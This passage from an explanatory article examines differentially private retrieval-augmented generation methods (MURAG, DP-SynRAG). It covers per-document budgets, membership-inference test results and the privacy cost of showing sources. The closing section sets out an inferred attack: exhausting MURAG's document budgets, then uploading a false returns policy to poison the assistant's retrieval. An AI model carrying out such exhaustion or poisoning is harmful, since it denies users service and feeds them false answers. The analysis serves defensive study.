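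An operator could give each account a total budget of 10 and close the account when that runs out. But an attacker with ten accounts would have a combined budget of 100, so this approach has the same weakness as a lifetime limit on questions.

#### MURAG retires documents

*Private-RAG* (2025) describes a method called MURAG, which gives each document its own budget. When a document's similarity to a question passes a fixed threshold, the system charges that document for the answer. Once a document can't afford another charge, the system stops using it. If a document can afford M charges of ε_q each, its total loss is at most

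M × ε_q

however many questions people ask and however many accounts they use. A document that no question has charged keeps its full budget.

The main experiments used an M of 1 and an epsilon of 10, so each document's budget could be drawn on only once. Zhang calculates that under those settings, if questions are independent and one in a hundred draws on a document's budget, the document has an even chance of lasting about 70 questions. If one in four does, that falls to fewer than three. A shop that gets a thousand questions a day, a quarter of them about returns, would probably lose the use of its returns policy within minutes.

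The fixed threshold also wastes budget. If 40 support tickets pass it but the model reads only the best five, MURAG still deducts budget for all 40. A variant, MURAG-ADA, uses part of the budget to choose a threshold for each question, so that only about as many documents pass as the model needs. *Private-RAG* reports that this variant works particularly well for sets of related questions, which tend to use the same documents.

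With three language models, the two methods gave better answers to 100 questions than a model without retrieval. This is a low standard for a shop, whose returns policy isn't in any model's training data. An average over 100 questions can also hide a decline. If the first 50 answers are good and the next 50 are poor because the relevant documents are gone, the average may be the same as for a system that gives consistently mediocre answers. Zhang recommends plotting answer quality against the number of questions already asked.

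How well MURAG works therefore depends on how much the questions overlap. In its open-domain tests, most documents came up for only one or two of the hundred questions. In tests where answering a question required linking several facts, many documents came up repeatedly. A clinic's staff would probably ask many questions about the same few patients, which is a harder case for MURAG.

#### DP-SynRAG writes a substitute collection

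*Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) presents DP-SynRAG, which uses its whole privacy budget before anyone asks a question. It groups similar documents using noisy keyword counts, removes outliers, and has a language model write new text from each group. The model combines the next-word scores from many documents and limits each document's influence. The assistant then searches only the synthetic text.

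Zhang gives the privacy budget as ε = 10 and δ = 0.001, however many questions users ask. As long as the system never reads the original documents again, questions reveal nothing more about them than the synthetic collection already does. Questions don't use up the collection, so it doesn't gradually lose documents as MURAG does.

The synthetic text loses detail. It can describe a headphone fault that 300 tickets mention, but the contents of a single note listing the warehouse shifts will probably disappear, and no later question can recover them. The paper stresses that accurate answers depend on preserving the distinctive features of the original documents. DP-SynRAG's grouping step is meant to help preserve them, because text generated from random sets of documents captures only their broad features.

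Adding new documents can also weaken the privacy guarantee. If the shop regenerated its synthetic collection from the originals every month to include them, at an epsilon of 10 each time, basic composition would give a total epsilon of 120 after a year for a document that was there throughout. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a δ of 0.001 would allow a system to reveal about ten of them in full, although nothing suggests that DP-SynRAG does this.

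#### What tests at epsilon 10 show

The defences performed better in attack tests than their formal guarantees promise. Zhang reports that at an epsilon of 10, S2MIA against DPSparseVoteRAG and the Interrogation Attack against MURAG both had AUCs of 0.45–0.53, close to random guessing. Without protection, the AUCs were 0.61–0.66.

These results apply to the particular attacks and collections tested, but the guarantee at that epsilon would allow an AUC of up to 0.99995. The attacks were also fairly weak to begin with, whereas the Interrogation Attack had reached an AUC of 0.96 in one test in its original paper. MURAG's retirement rule may explain part of its result, because a target document whose privacy budget allows only one use is retired before the attacker can ask the other 29 questions.

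Zhang found no justification in these papers for using an epsilon of 10 in a real deployment, and suggests that researchers use it because the methods become useful at that value.

### People with many records

The guarantees apply to each document, so they don't by themselves give the same protection to a patient who has several. If the clinic holds 20 letters about one person and the system guarantees an epsilon of 10 per document, the general bound for that person is 20 × 10, or 200. A closer analysis of a particular method might give a lower figure.

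The δ can become meaningless even faster. With an epsilon of 10 and a δ of 0.0001, just two documents raise the person's δ above 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees nothing. MURAG avoids this problem because its guarantee has no δ, though its epsilon still grows with the number of records.

The clinic could merge each patient's letters into one document, but it would first need a reliable record of which letters belong to whom. The retriever would then rank and fetch a patient's whole history as one unit, which changes what the model reads and may make answers less precise. Tests of two of the methods used conversations between patients and doctors, with each conversation as a separate document. Zhang notes that we can't tell from those tests how many conversations came from the same person.

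### Why showing sources breaks the guarantee

An assistant that displays its source passages can't meet these guarantees. The clinic's system has zero probability of showing a patient's letter that isn't in the collection, and a probability above zero if it is. Multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero, so no ε is large enough, and δ has to be at least the probability of showing the letter. If the system always shows what it fetches, δ has to be 1, which is no protection.

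Choosing at random which real passages to show doesn't solve this. Each identifiable document could appear with probability at most δ, so users would almost never see a source. A system could instead show synthetic passages or citations with the identifying details removed, but either would need its own privacy analysis.

This conflicts with a useful defence against poisoning, because citations help an employee notice that an answer about returns came from a stranger's ticket. An operator can still keep a private log of the passages behind each answer, but the guarantee no longer holds against anyone who can read that log.

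### Could an attacker use up the budgets on purpose?

MURAG's rules imply that an attacker could deliberately use up documents' query budgets. Zhang describes documents running out through ordinary use. The deliberate attack below is an inference from the same rules, not a published experiment.

If each document could be charged only once, a single question about opened headphones would retire the shop's returns policy for everyone. The same question would also retire 40 related documents if they passed the threshold. The attacker doesn't need to see a useful answer and could ask about each popular subject in turn. If every question charged five random documents, 1,386 questions would retire half of a collection of 10,000, which would take 2.3 hours at 10 questions a minute.

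Allowing ten charges per document would raise the number of random questions to about 19,300, but a chosen document would still need only ten. The total privacy loss would also be ten times as high unless each answer used a smaller epsilon. Restoring the budgets every month wouldn't solve the problem, because losses from earlier months would still count.

The operator could let each account use a document only once, so that it would take ten accounts to retire a document limited to ten uses. But an honest customer who asked a follow-up question about the returns policy would then get an answer that didn't use the policy document.

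An attacker who can also upload documents could retire the genuine returns policy by exhausting its budget, then file a ticket containing a false policy, which would start with a full budget. MURAG's noisy voting limits the influence of a single document, but it protects less once the documents that would have outvoted the false one are gone. DP-SynRAG avoids this form of exhaustion because questions don't use up its budget.
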